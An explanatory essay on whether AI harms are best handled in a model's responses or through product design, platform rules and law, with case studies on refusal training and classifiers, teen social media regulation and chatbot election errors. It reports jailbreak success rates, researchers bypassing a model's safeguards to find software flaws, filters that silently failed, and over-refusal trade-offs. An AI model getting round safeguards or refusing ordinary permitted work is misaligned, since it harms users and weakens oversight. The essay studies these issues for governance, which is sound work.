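# Which AI harms can be addressed in the response and which need system-level governance

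## Four layers at which an AI harm can be addressed

An AI harm is an injury or loss that people suffer through the use of an AI system, for example from a wrong medical answer, a faked photograph, a break-in on a company's network, or a job application that software rejects for a bad reason. Companies and governments can act against such harms at four layers. A developer can change what its AI model writes, the product around the model, or the rules on who may use it, and a legislature can change what the law requires of everyone involved. People who work on AI safety disagree about which layer deserves most of the effort, and the answer depends a good deal on the harm.

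For example, a parent asks a chatbot how much liquid painkiller to give a child, and the chatbot answers with ten times the right dose.

The innermost layer is the *response*, one output of an AI model to one request, whether text, an image or a single action. A response-level safeguard checks or changes one response at a time. In this example, the developer could train the model to ask for the child's weight before it gives a dose, or run a filter over each answer to catch implausible doses.

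*Product design* covers how the service around the model works, including its defaults, memory, notifications, time limits, age settings and permissions. The company could have users enter the child's weight and the strength of the medicine in a form. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, would then look up the dose in a table that pharmacists had checked.

*Platform policy* means the rules that a company enforces on accounts, uses, access and distribution. The developer could require a pharmacist's review before other businesses sell dosing apps built on its model, and cut off businesses that didn't comply. An app store could refuse to list apps that hadn't been reviewed.

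The fourth layer is *law*. A legislature could require tests before sale or reports of serious errors, or make the company pay for injuries. Such laws can change what companies find worth doing at the other three layers, though they don't correct a particular dose. Product design, platform policy and law together make up *system-level governance*.

Safety engineers were working on this kind of problem long before chatbots. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. The engineer works back from that hazard to its possible causes, human or technical, down to a sticking valve, then adds controls until the risk is acceptable. Standards in the field also rank the controls. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that inherently safe design comes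 first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. By that ranking, the lookup table comes first, then the filter, then a line of text advising the parent to ask a pharmacist.

### How safeguards on the response work

One such safeguard is the trained refusal. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer uses examples and rewards to train it to decline certain requests. In the simple form of this training, the model learns to comply or refuse based on a request's apparent intent. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes that boundary as brittle, especially for dual-use requests, where the same knowledge serves both defenders and attackers. It describes a replacement that bases the reward on the model's output instead. The model loses reward for unsafe content in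 proportion to its severity and earns reward for help, even when that help is indirect, so it can learn to give a general answer and leave out the operational detail. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier o3, the new training improved safety on dual-use prompts and made the remaining failures less severe.

A classifier is a separate program that reads requests, responses, or both and sorts them into categories such as allowed and blocked. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports results for two generations. The first used separate classifiers for requests and responses. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computing and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The second generation reads the response alongside the request and works in two stages. A lightweight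 probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. More false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads only to a second check. In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries and required about 1% more computing.

A classifier can return a policy category and a confidence score along with its verdict, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) does. An operator can then automatically block requests flagged with high confidence as seeking help with a cyberattack, and send uncertain flags for regulated advice to a human reviewer.

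Somebody still has to choose the score at which blocking starts. Suppose *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the classifier can read. Blocking a harmless request (a false positive) has some cost, and letting a harmful one through (a false negative) has another. Blocking makes sense when the expected cost of a miss is the larger of the two:

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong block

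If an operator thinks letting a harmful request through is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, it should block every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Of the requests right at that threshold, 99 in 100 are harmless. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error; that takes a better classifier or more information. When a harm is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless requests. Theorists have also proved limits on what such filters can catch.

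According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. By early August, it had rewritten the rules from which the blocking classifier learns, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses, and retrained it. Diversions to the weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Some of that gain came from a classifier that draws finer distinctions, and some from a narrower safety margin. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for harmful queries that the new classifier misses, saying only that it had verified that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content.

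### The dispute over whether safety belongs to the model

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the claim in the title. Their main example is phishing, the use of fake messages to lure people into opening something malicious. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is close and that the recipient should open the attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. A developer therefore couldn't prevent its model from writing phishing emails without preventing it from writing emails at all.

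They find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary biology. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories accurately, then add the misleading context somewhere else. Neither needs a jailbreak, so making refusals harder to evade doesn't prevent this misuse. A filter that has to infer intent from such requests will miss some misuse and refuse some innocent people.

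Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be placed where attackers use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and blacklists of web addresses. They also favour monitoring accounts after the fact, because an analyst who can see hundreds of queries, and perhaps a real attack that followed, has far more evidence than a filter that checks a single query.

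Their claim is narrower than the title. It concerns misuse, and it has exceptions. For example, they want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They exclude reliance on wrong medical or legal advice, where they say studying models makes sense. The tenfold dose is a case of this kind, so it isn't a counterexample.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied on 2 May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe accepts several of their points but rejects the general rule. Some interventions make sense in the model, others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Finding the best place takes skill and care, and a blanket statement that excludes either level doesn't help.

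The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor allowed exceptions and never called model training useless. They disagree about how much a model's lack of context weakens the case for acting in the model, and a correction to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay helps O'Keefe's side. The essay originally listed sexual images made without consent as another exception. Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown agreed, but they added that refusing all nudes is a worthwhile trade that many developers make. A model without context can evidently still prevent a harm if its developer is willing to give up the whole category. For most products, that sacrifices little when the category is nudes but much more when it is email.

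Biology has since moved towards the other side of that line. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor treated a refusal to help with any bioengineering as a sign that the approach had failed, partly because the dangerous information was already on the internet and the hard steps were in the laboratory. By 2026 Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable anywhere else, and it accepted something close to that blanket refusal. Anthropic has not settled on that policy, though. It still sends requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, but it plans a trusted access programme for professional researchers. The programme would move part of the decision from the classifier to platform policy, broadly in line with the 2024 essay.

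*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that safety systems which infer a user's situation from the text of a request are easy to deceive, and proposes checking the user instead, for example by asking for proof of institutional affiliation. The essay *Open problems with Claude's constitution* gives the example of a user who says she is a nurse. If that claim unlocks an answer, other users will learn to make it, and it will soon be worthless without a signal that is hard to fake. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on computers, *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the text a model reads does not contain the user's intent or the authority the user has granted. It recommends least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs and enforcing that limit outside the model.

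In *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (March 2026), the engineer Jeffrey Snover goes further, treating AI as a component and safety as a property of the system that engineers build around it. If an app can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", it hardly matters how clever the model is. That is true of the app, but a general chatbot is useful because nobody has restricted its outputs this way.

Starting with the model also has defenders. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, from January 2026, attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to flaws in the model, such as harmful values or limited knowledge. This is plausible for errors and for a model's own misconduct, but less so for the phishing email, where the model may have done nothing wrong. The engineers' ranking of controls also gives some support to starting with the model, because a model that never acquired a dangerous ability needs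 no safeguards against its use. But Ziosi and colleagues report that current methods for removing an ability suppress it in most situations, and that adversaries can bring it back by prompting or retraining the model.

Both the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommend defence in depth, which means layering imperfect controls, some of them outside the model. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify which layer to rely on most for a particular harm.

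### Four questions to ask of any case

1. Is the harm visible in one response? A tenfold overdose is, to anyone who has the right figure. Other harms build up. Ziosi and colleagues note that harm often comes from the sum of a system's behaviour across many uses, while developers test many of their controls on short interactions.

2. Does the safeguard have the context to judge it? A dose that suits one child is dangerous for another, so a filter needs the weight and the other medicines. A form can collect those. Nothing in a request for an image proves that the person shown consented.

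3. Does its operator control every route to the harm? In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts, the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody until 1 July. Its tests showed that several less capable models, including other companies', could find the same flaws. The problem is harder with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the reach of the developer's filters. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed twenty ways of governing AI at the point of use. Fifteen already rest on technology in commercial use, but that readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not highly capable.

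4. Does the operator have a reason to act? A chatbot that overdoses children is terrible for business. In other cases the incentive runs the wrong way. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer which tests thoroughly for misuse may discover a danger it cannot fix, and would then have to admit releasing the model knowingly. They want outsiders to lead such tests. They also note that defences outside the model impose large costs on the rest of society, and that in 2024 the law had no tool to make developers bear a share.

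### False assurance

False assurance is confidence that a harm is under control, based on a safeguard or test that does not measure that harm. A simple integration fault can cause it. In one experiment in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the testers sent material to several filters both as text and as images. Two of the filters could read only text, and the test software dropped the image before calling them. On images, these two blocked none of the 300 inputs, of which 100 were harmful, 100 were harmless but chosen to be hard to tell from harmful ones, and 100 were ordinary harmless inputs. A report on false positives alone would have shown a perfect score. A count of refusals by the whole system could also have hidden the fault, because refusals by the model behind the filter would have been counted as the filter's. On text, the same two filters blocked harmful inputs at rates 80 and 87 percentage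 points higher than those for ordinary harmless ones.

A test can also measure responses correctly but miss what happens to people. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of studies on chatbots and patient information, found that chatbots were generally accurate on common medical questions and less accurate on complex or rare conditions. It also found that their answers often required a university-level reader. A check on the chatbot's text would record a success even if the parent in the example was told the correct dose but measured out the wrong one.

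Testing whether a chatbot's advice helps people requires observing what they do with it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports an experiment in which 1,298 adults in the UK responded to medical scenarios as if they were at home. Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers scored those choices against the judgement of three physicians, so a chatbot would have counted as failing if it wrote an excellent answer but the participant still chose to stay at home in an emergency.

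## Social media and children: from removing posts to changing the design

Social media companies had to choose between judging individual items and changing the whole service long before chatbot developers did. On a platform such as Instagram or TikTok, classifiers detect posts that break the rules. A recommendation algorithm then picks which of the remaining posts each user sees, largely by predicting what will hold that user's attention. People write most of the posts, so the closest equivalent to a response-level safeguard is checking posts individually.

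### Matching known images

Checking items one by one works very well for photographs of child sexual abuse that investigators have already identified. A child-protection organisation computes a digital fingerprint of each photograph, a short string of numbers derived from the picture, and shares the fingerprints with platforms. The platforms compute the same kind of fingerprint for each upload and block any that match.

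The tools use a perceptual fingerprint, which barely changes when somebody shrinks the picture or saves it at lower quality. An ordinary checksum would not match the altered copy, because changing even one pixel changes the whole string. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the best-known perceptual fingerprint, PhotoDNA, in 2009. Facebook published another, PDQ, in 2019. PDQ reduces a picture to a small greyscale version and records its broad pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of those positions. Facebook suggested treating two pictures as the same if they differ in 31 or fewer, which leaves a wide margin against chance matches.

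The method works because a person has already made the hard judgement, and the software only has to recognise the item. The software doesn't need context either, because no caption or intention makes it lawful for a user to post the picture. A platform therefore loses nothing of value by blocking every copy.

New photographs and newly generated AI images have no fingerprints on the list, so a platform needs a classifier that judges the content to find them. The correct judgment again depends on context. In August 2022 the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

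Matching also doesn't address most of what worries parents about social media. Even if a platform blocked every known abuse image, its design could still keep a 13-year-old scrolling at three in the morning.

### Douek, Klonick and the limits of reviewing posts

Suppose a 14-year-old watches one dieting video to the end, and the algorithm then shows her two hundred more in a week. A moderator reviewing any one of them might rightly leave it up. Any harm comes from the algorithm's selection of videos rather than from a single video.

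In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek (2022) makes a general version of this argument. She wants regulation to target how companies design their services and set up their automated tools, because they make the important decisions at that stage, before moderators rule on any post. Lawmakers and scholars, she writes, tend to picture content moderation as a kind of court, in which moderators apply rules to one post after another and users can appeal. That picture suggests making platforms accountable by giving users more rights in each case. She thinks this produces "accountability theatre", because platforms handle far too many posts for individual rulings to add up to control of the system.

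In her 2023 reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Kate Klonick objects that hardly anyone held the view Douek attacks. Douek bases her "standard picture" on eight works, including one by Klonick, who says that none of them describes moderation so crudely. Scholars had been writing about platforms as systems of governance for two decades. Klonick also finds Douek's argument logically flawed, because individual decisions are part of the moderation system and nobody can understand the system while ignoring them. She worries that an either-or choice between individual rights and systemic regulation could lead users to lose the appeals and transparency that advocates fought hard for. Nor does she consider Douek's alternative modest, since it includes a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation.

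Klonick is more convincing than Douek about what earlier scholars wrote, but Douek's practical point still holds, since Klonick agrees that the problems are systemic. A child who reports a threatening message needs someone to rule on it quickly. But even if the child wins every appeal, the company's feed is still designed to be hard to stop using.

### How the law moved towards design

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write. If a stranger's post encourages a teenager to starve herself, her family generally cannot sue the platform for carrying it. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore looked for claims based on what the platforms had built rather than on what users had posted.

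They had an early success in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product. Their complaint did not depend on what anybody had posted.

A feed is harder to classify because the company designs it but it consists of other people's posts. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling a large group of suits against social media companies in Oakland, California, let claims about weak parental controls and age checks proceed. She ruled that Section 230 blocked those about recommendation algorithms and the endless feed. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled differently on recommendations in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the case of a ten-year-old who died attempting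 a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. It treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover.

State attorneys general also sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, under consumer-protection law. They accused it of building features that encouraged excessive use and of misleading the public about the risks. In June 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the states' case before trial because the two sides disputed the facts about deception and harmful design, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

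The European Union and the United Kingdom require online services by law to examine their design. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with more than 45 million monthly EU users must assess the risks its service creates at least once a year, including those to children and those from its recommendation system. It must then reduce those risks and submit to an independent audit. The European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services that children are likely to use to assess how their features and algorithms could expose children to harm. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It has since opened an investigation under the Act into images made with the chatbot Grok.

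Both laws leave the first draft of the risk assessment to the company. A platform can write a long document about risks and change little, so the laws' effect depends heavily on whether the regulator disputes the assessment. The Commission did so in February 2026, when it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act. The finding concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommendation system, not any individual video.

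### The Meta settlement

The states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later in a settlement. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, and the commonly reported figure of $18 billion combines the two deals. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement with 29 of the states on the day of the settlement, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported. Most of the obligations last ten years.

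New Mexico stayed out and pursued its own case. A jury there had returned a $375 million verdict against Meta in March. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) criticised the verdict as a threat to private communication and anonymous speech. A judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and change its apps. Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

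The table lists the main terms for users aged 13 to 17, drawn from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and a close reading of the agreement by the digital-rights group EFF (2026).

| Feature | What a teenager gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram together | On by default |
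| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., except messaging | On by default |
| Notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or in school hours | On by default |
| Like counts | Hidden | On by default |
| Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Unavailable | On by default |
| Autoplay | Videos play unless the teenager switches it off | Opt-in protection |
| Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed unless the teenager switches | Opt-in protection |
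| Infinite scroll | Unchanged | Outside the settlement |

The two-hour limit does not apply to videos and audio lasting at least 22 minutes. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day. Only a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's can lift the time limit or the night block. EFF objects to this link because it shows the parent the usernames of the teenager's connections and of everyone who messages the teenager, and lets the parent take over the controls for autoplay and recommendations.

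The agreement is mostly about design, but one term covers individual items by requiring Meta to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Klonick's point still applies to that term.

#### The age checks

These rules don't protect teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults. Until now, Meta has mostly relied on the birthdate that users enter, with some AI checks to catch people who lie. Under the settlement, it has a year to apply age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating age) to every user in the participating states. The agreement also sets maximum error rates, which make it unusually easy to tell whether Meta has complied.

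The agreement limits the share of minors who can be wrongly classed as adults. It calls these errors false positives, though in the terms used for harm classifiers they are misses. For methods sold by outside vendors, the limit after one year is 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. For methods Meta develops itself, the limits start at 7% and 14% and fall to 5% and 10% in the second year. The limits are higher for the older group, presumably because a 17-year-old is hard to tell from an 18-year-old.

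The measure has a large gap because the text that EFF reproduces excludes "method circumvention" from the error rates. A 15-year-old who gets through by holding up an older brother's face would not count against the 3%. Meta has to discourage such tricks, limit repeated attempts and watch adult accounts for signs of a teenager. Even so, the reported error rate could be low while many teenagers got around the check, so it would not measure the share of teenagers left unprotected.

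The agreement sets no limit on how many adults can be misclassified as minors, and gives those adults only a right to appeal. Meta therefore has a target only for minors classified as adults, and can meet it by misclassifying more adults. Suppose that 1,000 of every 10,000 users are teenagers, and that the check catches 930 of them but also flags 5% of the 9,000 adults. Then 450 adults end up in teen accounts, about a third of everyone there. EFF also objects that even users who are classified correctly have to let Meta estimate their age. By EFF's reading, a new user who has not done so after 14 days gets a teenager's account by default.

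#### Béjar and Golin on what the design still does

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, was the first witness at the trial. In ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), he praises the age checks because they come with targets and independent tests. His main objection is that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". He compares the time limit to a rule allowing two hours of cigarettes a day. The limit doesn't change what the feed delivers in those two hours, and a teenager left craving more by the feed may be distressed when the time runs out. Béjar wants outsiders to measure the harm young people actually experience, and Meta to be required to reduce it.

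Josh Golin, who runs the children's online safety group Fairplay, was disappointed that the settlement does not switch off recommendation algorithms by default. He says these algorithms connect children to predators and lead them down "dangerous rabbit holes". He also thinks the settlement relies too much on tools for parents.

The settlement offers a chronological feed, which is a weak answer to Golin. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that few users change a default. She added that users tend to dislike chronological feeds, so making one the only alternative almost guarantees that few will choose it. She would have let users build a feed from topics and people they choose. Stanford's Jennifer King told Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that the settlement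 also leaves infinite scroll in place.

The settlement restricts when and for how long teenagers can use the apps more firmly than it restricts how the apps choose what to show them. The recommendation algorithm and the endless feed are also the features for which Section 230 gave Meta the most protection in 2023. The overlap may be a coincidence, since the terms were negotiated privately. But both features are central to how Meta earns its money, and it's hard to imagine the company giving them up without getting a lot in return.

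#### Who checks, and what rivals do

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and will report to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told them that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. JURIST says the public will get summaries. Either way, parents and outside researchers are unlikely to see the data. They also can't sue over violations, because only the participating governments can enforce the terms in court. Families and school districts can still pursue their own claims about harm.

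Teenagers will also look for ways round the rules. Meta has agreed to identify suspected second accounts, but one expert in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) thought a determined teenager would still find a way.

The easiest way for teenagers to get around restrictions on one app is to open another. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta said that teenagers do this and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. Meta has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but independent researchers also told Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, that the deal would work only if those companies joined.

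The negotiators tried to solve this by making about $5 billion of Meta's payment due only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat become bound by similar obligations, through settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance. In that case, Meta's daily limit would also drop to one hour and its night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, the platform-law scholar Daphne Keller (2026) writes that she knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok agreed to a similar condition a month later, when it settled with Alabama for $116.2 million and promised another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it.

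This arrangement may well produce a common standard faster than Congress would. It also gives the states a financial reason to spread the terms Meta accepted, including those Béjar and Golin consider too weak.

#### The free-speech objection

In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, Jeff Kosseff (2026) says that the states could not have passed several of the settlement's rules as laws. A federal appeals court had blocked a California rule on like counts because the state had less restrictive ways to protect children's mental health. Kosseff sees the settlement as a way around such rulings. He doubts that Meta consented freely, because it had warned that it could face liability of up to $1.4 trillion. He also argues that Meta can't give away its users' right to speak and read anonymously.

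Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology shares some of these worries but told Jackson that the constitutional question is largely settled because two parties agreed to a contract. It isn't clear that users can challenge the contract.

The objection is strongest against the content rules. Meta already limits what teenagers see on subjects such as drugs, nudity and eating disorders, and the states can now sue it over how it applies those limits. EFF points out that Meta has used its policy on restricted goods to remove information about abortion medication. An attorney general who dislikes such information now has some leverage over Meta. A rule that stops notifications at night gives officials no comparable say over what teenagers read. This is a reason to prefer design rules where either kind would work.

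### How strong is the evidence that feed design harms children?

The case for regulating feeds depends on three claims: that design features make children use the apps more, that heavier use damages their health, and that restricting the features would undo some of the damage. Researchers have tested these claims separately, and the first has the best support.

In an experiment on adults during the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that those users spent substantially less time on the platforms. This means the algorithm holds people's attention, at least among adults. The study was about politics and did not test effects on children, such as on their sleep.

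The second link is much weaker. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. The correlation doesn't show that technology use lowers wellbeing, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones. An average can also hide a serious effect on a minority, and "digital technology" includes much more than social media feeds.

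Better causal evidence comes from Facebook's early years, when the company opened the site to American colleges one after another. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses the staggered dates to compare students who had access with students who didn't yet. Mental health worsened where Facebook arrived, by about 0.085 standard deviations on the study's index. The paper attributes this real but modest effect mainly to students comparing themselves with others. But Facebook had no news feed, algorithmic or otherwise, for most of that period, so the study is good evidence that social media can harm young adults but rather weak evidence that the feed is to blame. If anything, it supports hiding like counts more than banning infinite scroll.

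The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression since about 2010. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescent mental health, replied in *Nature* that the research does not support this, and that blaming the apps could distract from other causes. A committee of the US National Academies had concluded in December 2023 that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Haidt reasonably answers some of the studies that found no effect by arguing that studies of individuals miss effects on whole groups. A teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, whereas a rule for everyone would take the friends off social media too.

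The courts have not settled whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. The New Mexico judge found that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis, but the Oakland trial stopped before a verdict. On current evidence, blocking access at night is easy to defend because teenagers lose little and need the sleep, whether or not Haidt is right about social media and depression. The claim that a two-hour cap will noticeably improve their mental health is a guess.

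It is too early to tell whether that guess is right. The settlement took effect on 27 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, and Meta has until August 2027 to put its age checks in place. The new safeguards apply only in the United States, according to Fortune's *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (2026), so researchers could compare American teenagers with those elsewhere if Meta gave them the data.

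### Australia's under-16 ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has applied a blunter rule, requiring platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. Denmark and Malaysia have announced plans for their own bans.

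A ban avoids the argument over which feature causes the harm, since it removes the child's whole account. It also removes any benefit the account had, for example for a gay teenager in a small town whose friends are mostly online. And it depends on age checks even more than the Meta settlement does. A 14-year-old who passes for an adult on Instagram gets an adult's account, without the protections of a teen account.

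In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, and some of those accounts were probably dormant. The companies acted on a large scale, but the figure doesn't show how many children opened new accounts with a false age, moved to apps outside the ban or kept watching without logging in. Before the ban began, YouTube had warned that children who watch without an account lose the parental controls attached to it. To find out whether the ban helped, researchers will have to follow the children, including those who got round it, and measure things like sleep and distress.

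## Elections: wrong answers about voting and AI-made campaign advertisements

Chatbots gave many wrong answers about voting in the US midterm elections of November 2026. These errors are easier to verify than most harms people attribute to social media. Checking a voter registration deadline, for example, takes about a minute. The elections also brought a wave of campaign advertisements made with AI, and with many of those it is hard to say whether anybody was harmed.

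### Wrong answers about how to vote

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test how ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search answered voters' questions. The firm took popular questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The questions covered voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships. By late October the firm had collected 151,872 answers.

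In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The better measure of harm is the 5.9% of all the voting logistics answers that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step, since some errors would not harm a voter. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

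Chatbots did worse two years earlier. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that about 50 election officials, researchers and others rated answers from five models in January 2024 and judged about half of them inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the country. The questions and raters were different in 2026, so the drop from about half to 14% is only a rough guide to progress.

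#### The dispute over developer interfaces

In November 2026 NPR covered the nonprofit's test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic told NPR that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model without going through the Claude website. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

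Anthropic's point is technically sound. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that appears on Claude.ai when somebody asks about registration, polling places or election dates. The banner points to TurboVote, a voter guide run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. The website also adds standing instructions to every conversation. A business that builds its own app on Claude gets the model without the banner, and the app's users may never learn that the banner exists. The 2024 testers also used developer interfaces, and conceded in the Las Vegas Sun that these don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. They defended the method on the grounds that other AI services run on the same interfaces. Both the public chatbots and the developer interfaces are worth testing, as long as the results for each are reported separately.

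The banner probably doesn't explain much of Claude's error rate. It appears alongside the generated answer, as Tech Policy Press notes, so it wouldn't correct a wrong date. Web search matters more, because a model without it relies on training data that may predate the current rules. In Anthropic's April tests, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. If Claude still searched that often in October, missing searches could account for errors in at most 8% of answers, far fewer than one in three. Either search was off in much of the nonprofit's test, or Claude searched and still got the answer wrong. The nonprofit's results on the website suggest that Claude searched and still got it wrong.

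Anthropic concluded from the search figures that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". This was false assurance, because the test counted searches rather than correct answers. Anthropic also reported scores of 100% and 99.8% on 600 election prompts, half of them harmful requests that Claude should decline and half legitimate ones that it should help with. This second test measures whether Claude helps with the right requests. Giving a voter the wrong registration deadline still counts as helping with a legitimate request, so a high score is compatible with many wrong dates.

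#### Why the response is the right place to act

Voting rules are public, and an official has the final say on each one. A tester can check an answer against the state's website, and a developer can correct it before any voter sees it. When the answer depends on the state, a chatbot can ask where the voter lives. For example, voters can register on election day in Wisconsin but not in Texas. AI companies also don't profit from giving voters the wrong election date.

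A developer could also have its chatbot refuse to answer questions about elections, as Google's Gemini did with most such questions in 2024. A refusal can't give a voter a wrong date, but it leaves the voter to look elsewhere, possibly at a worse source. Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that the main chatbots were answering such questions by September 2026. The article also described a study that found nearly a third of their voting answers incomplete or outdated.

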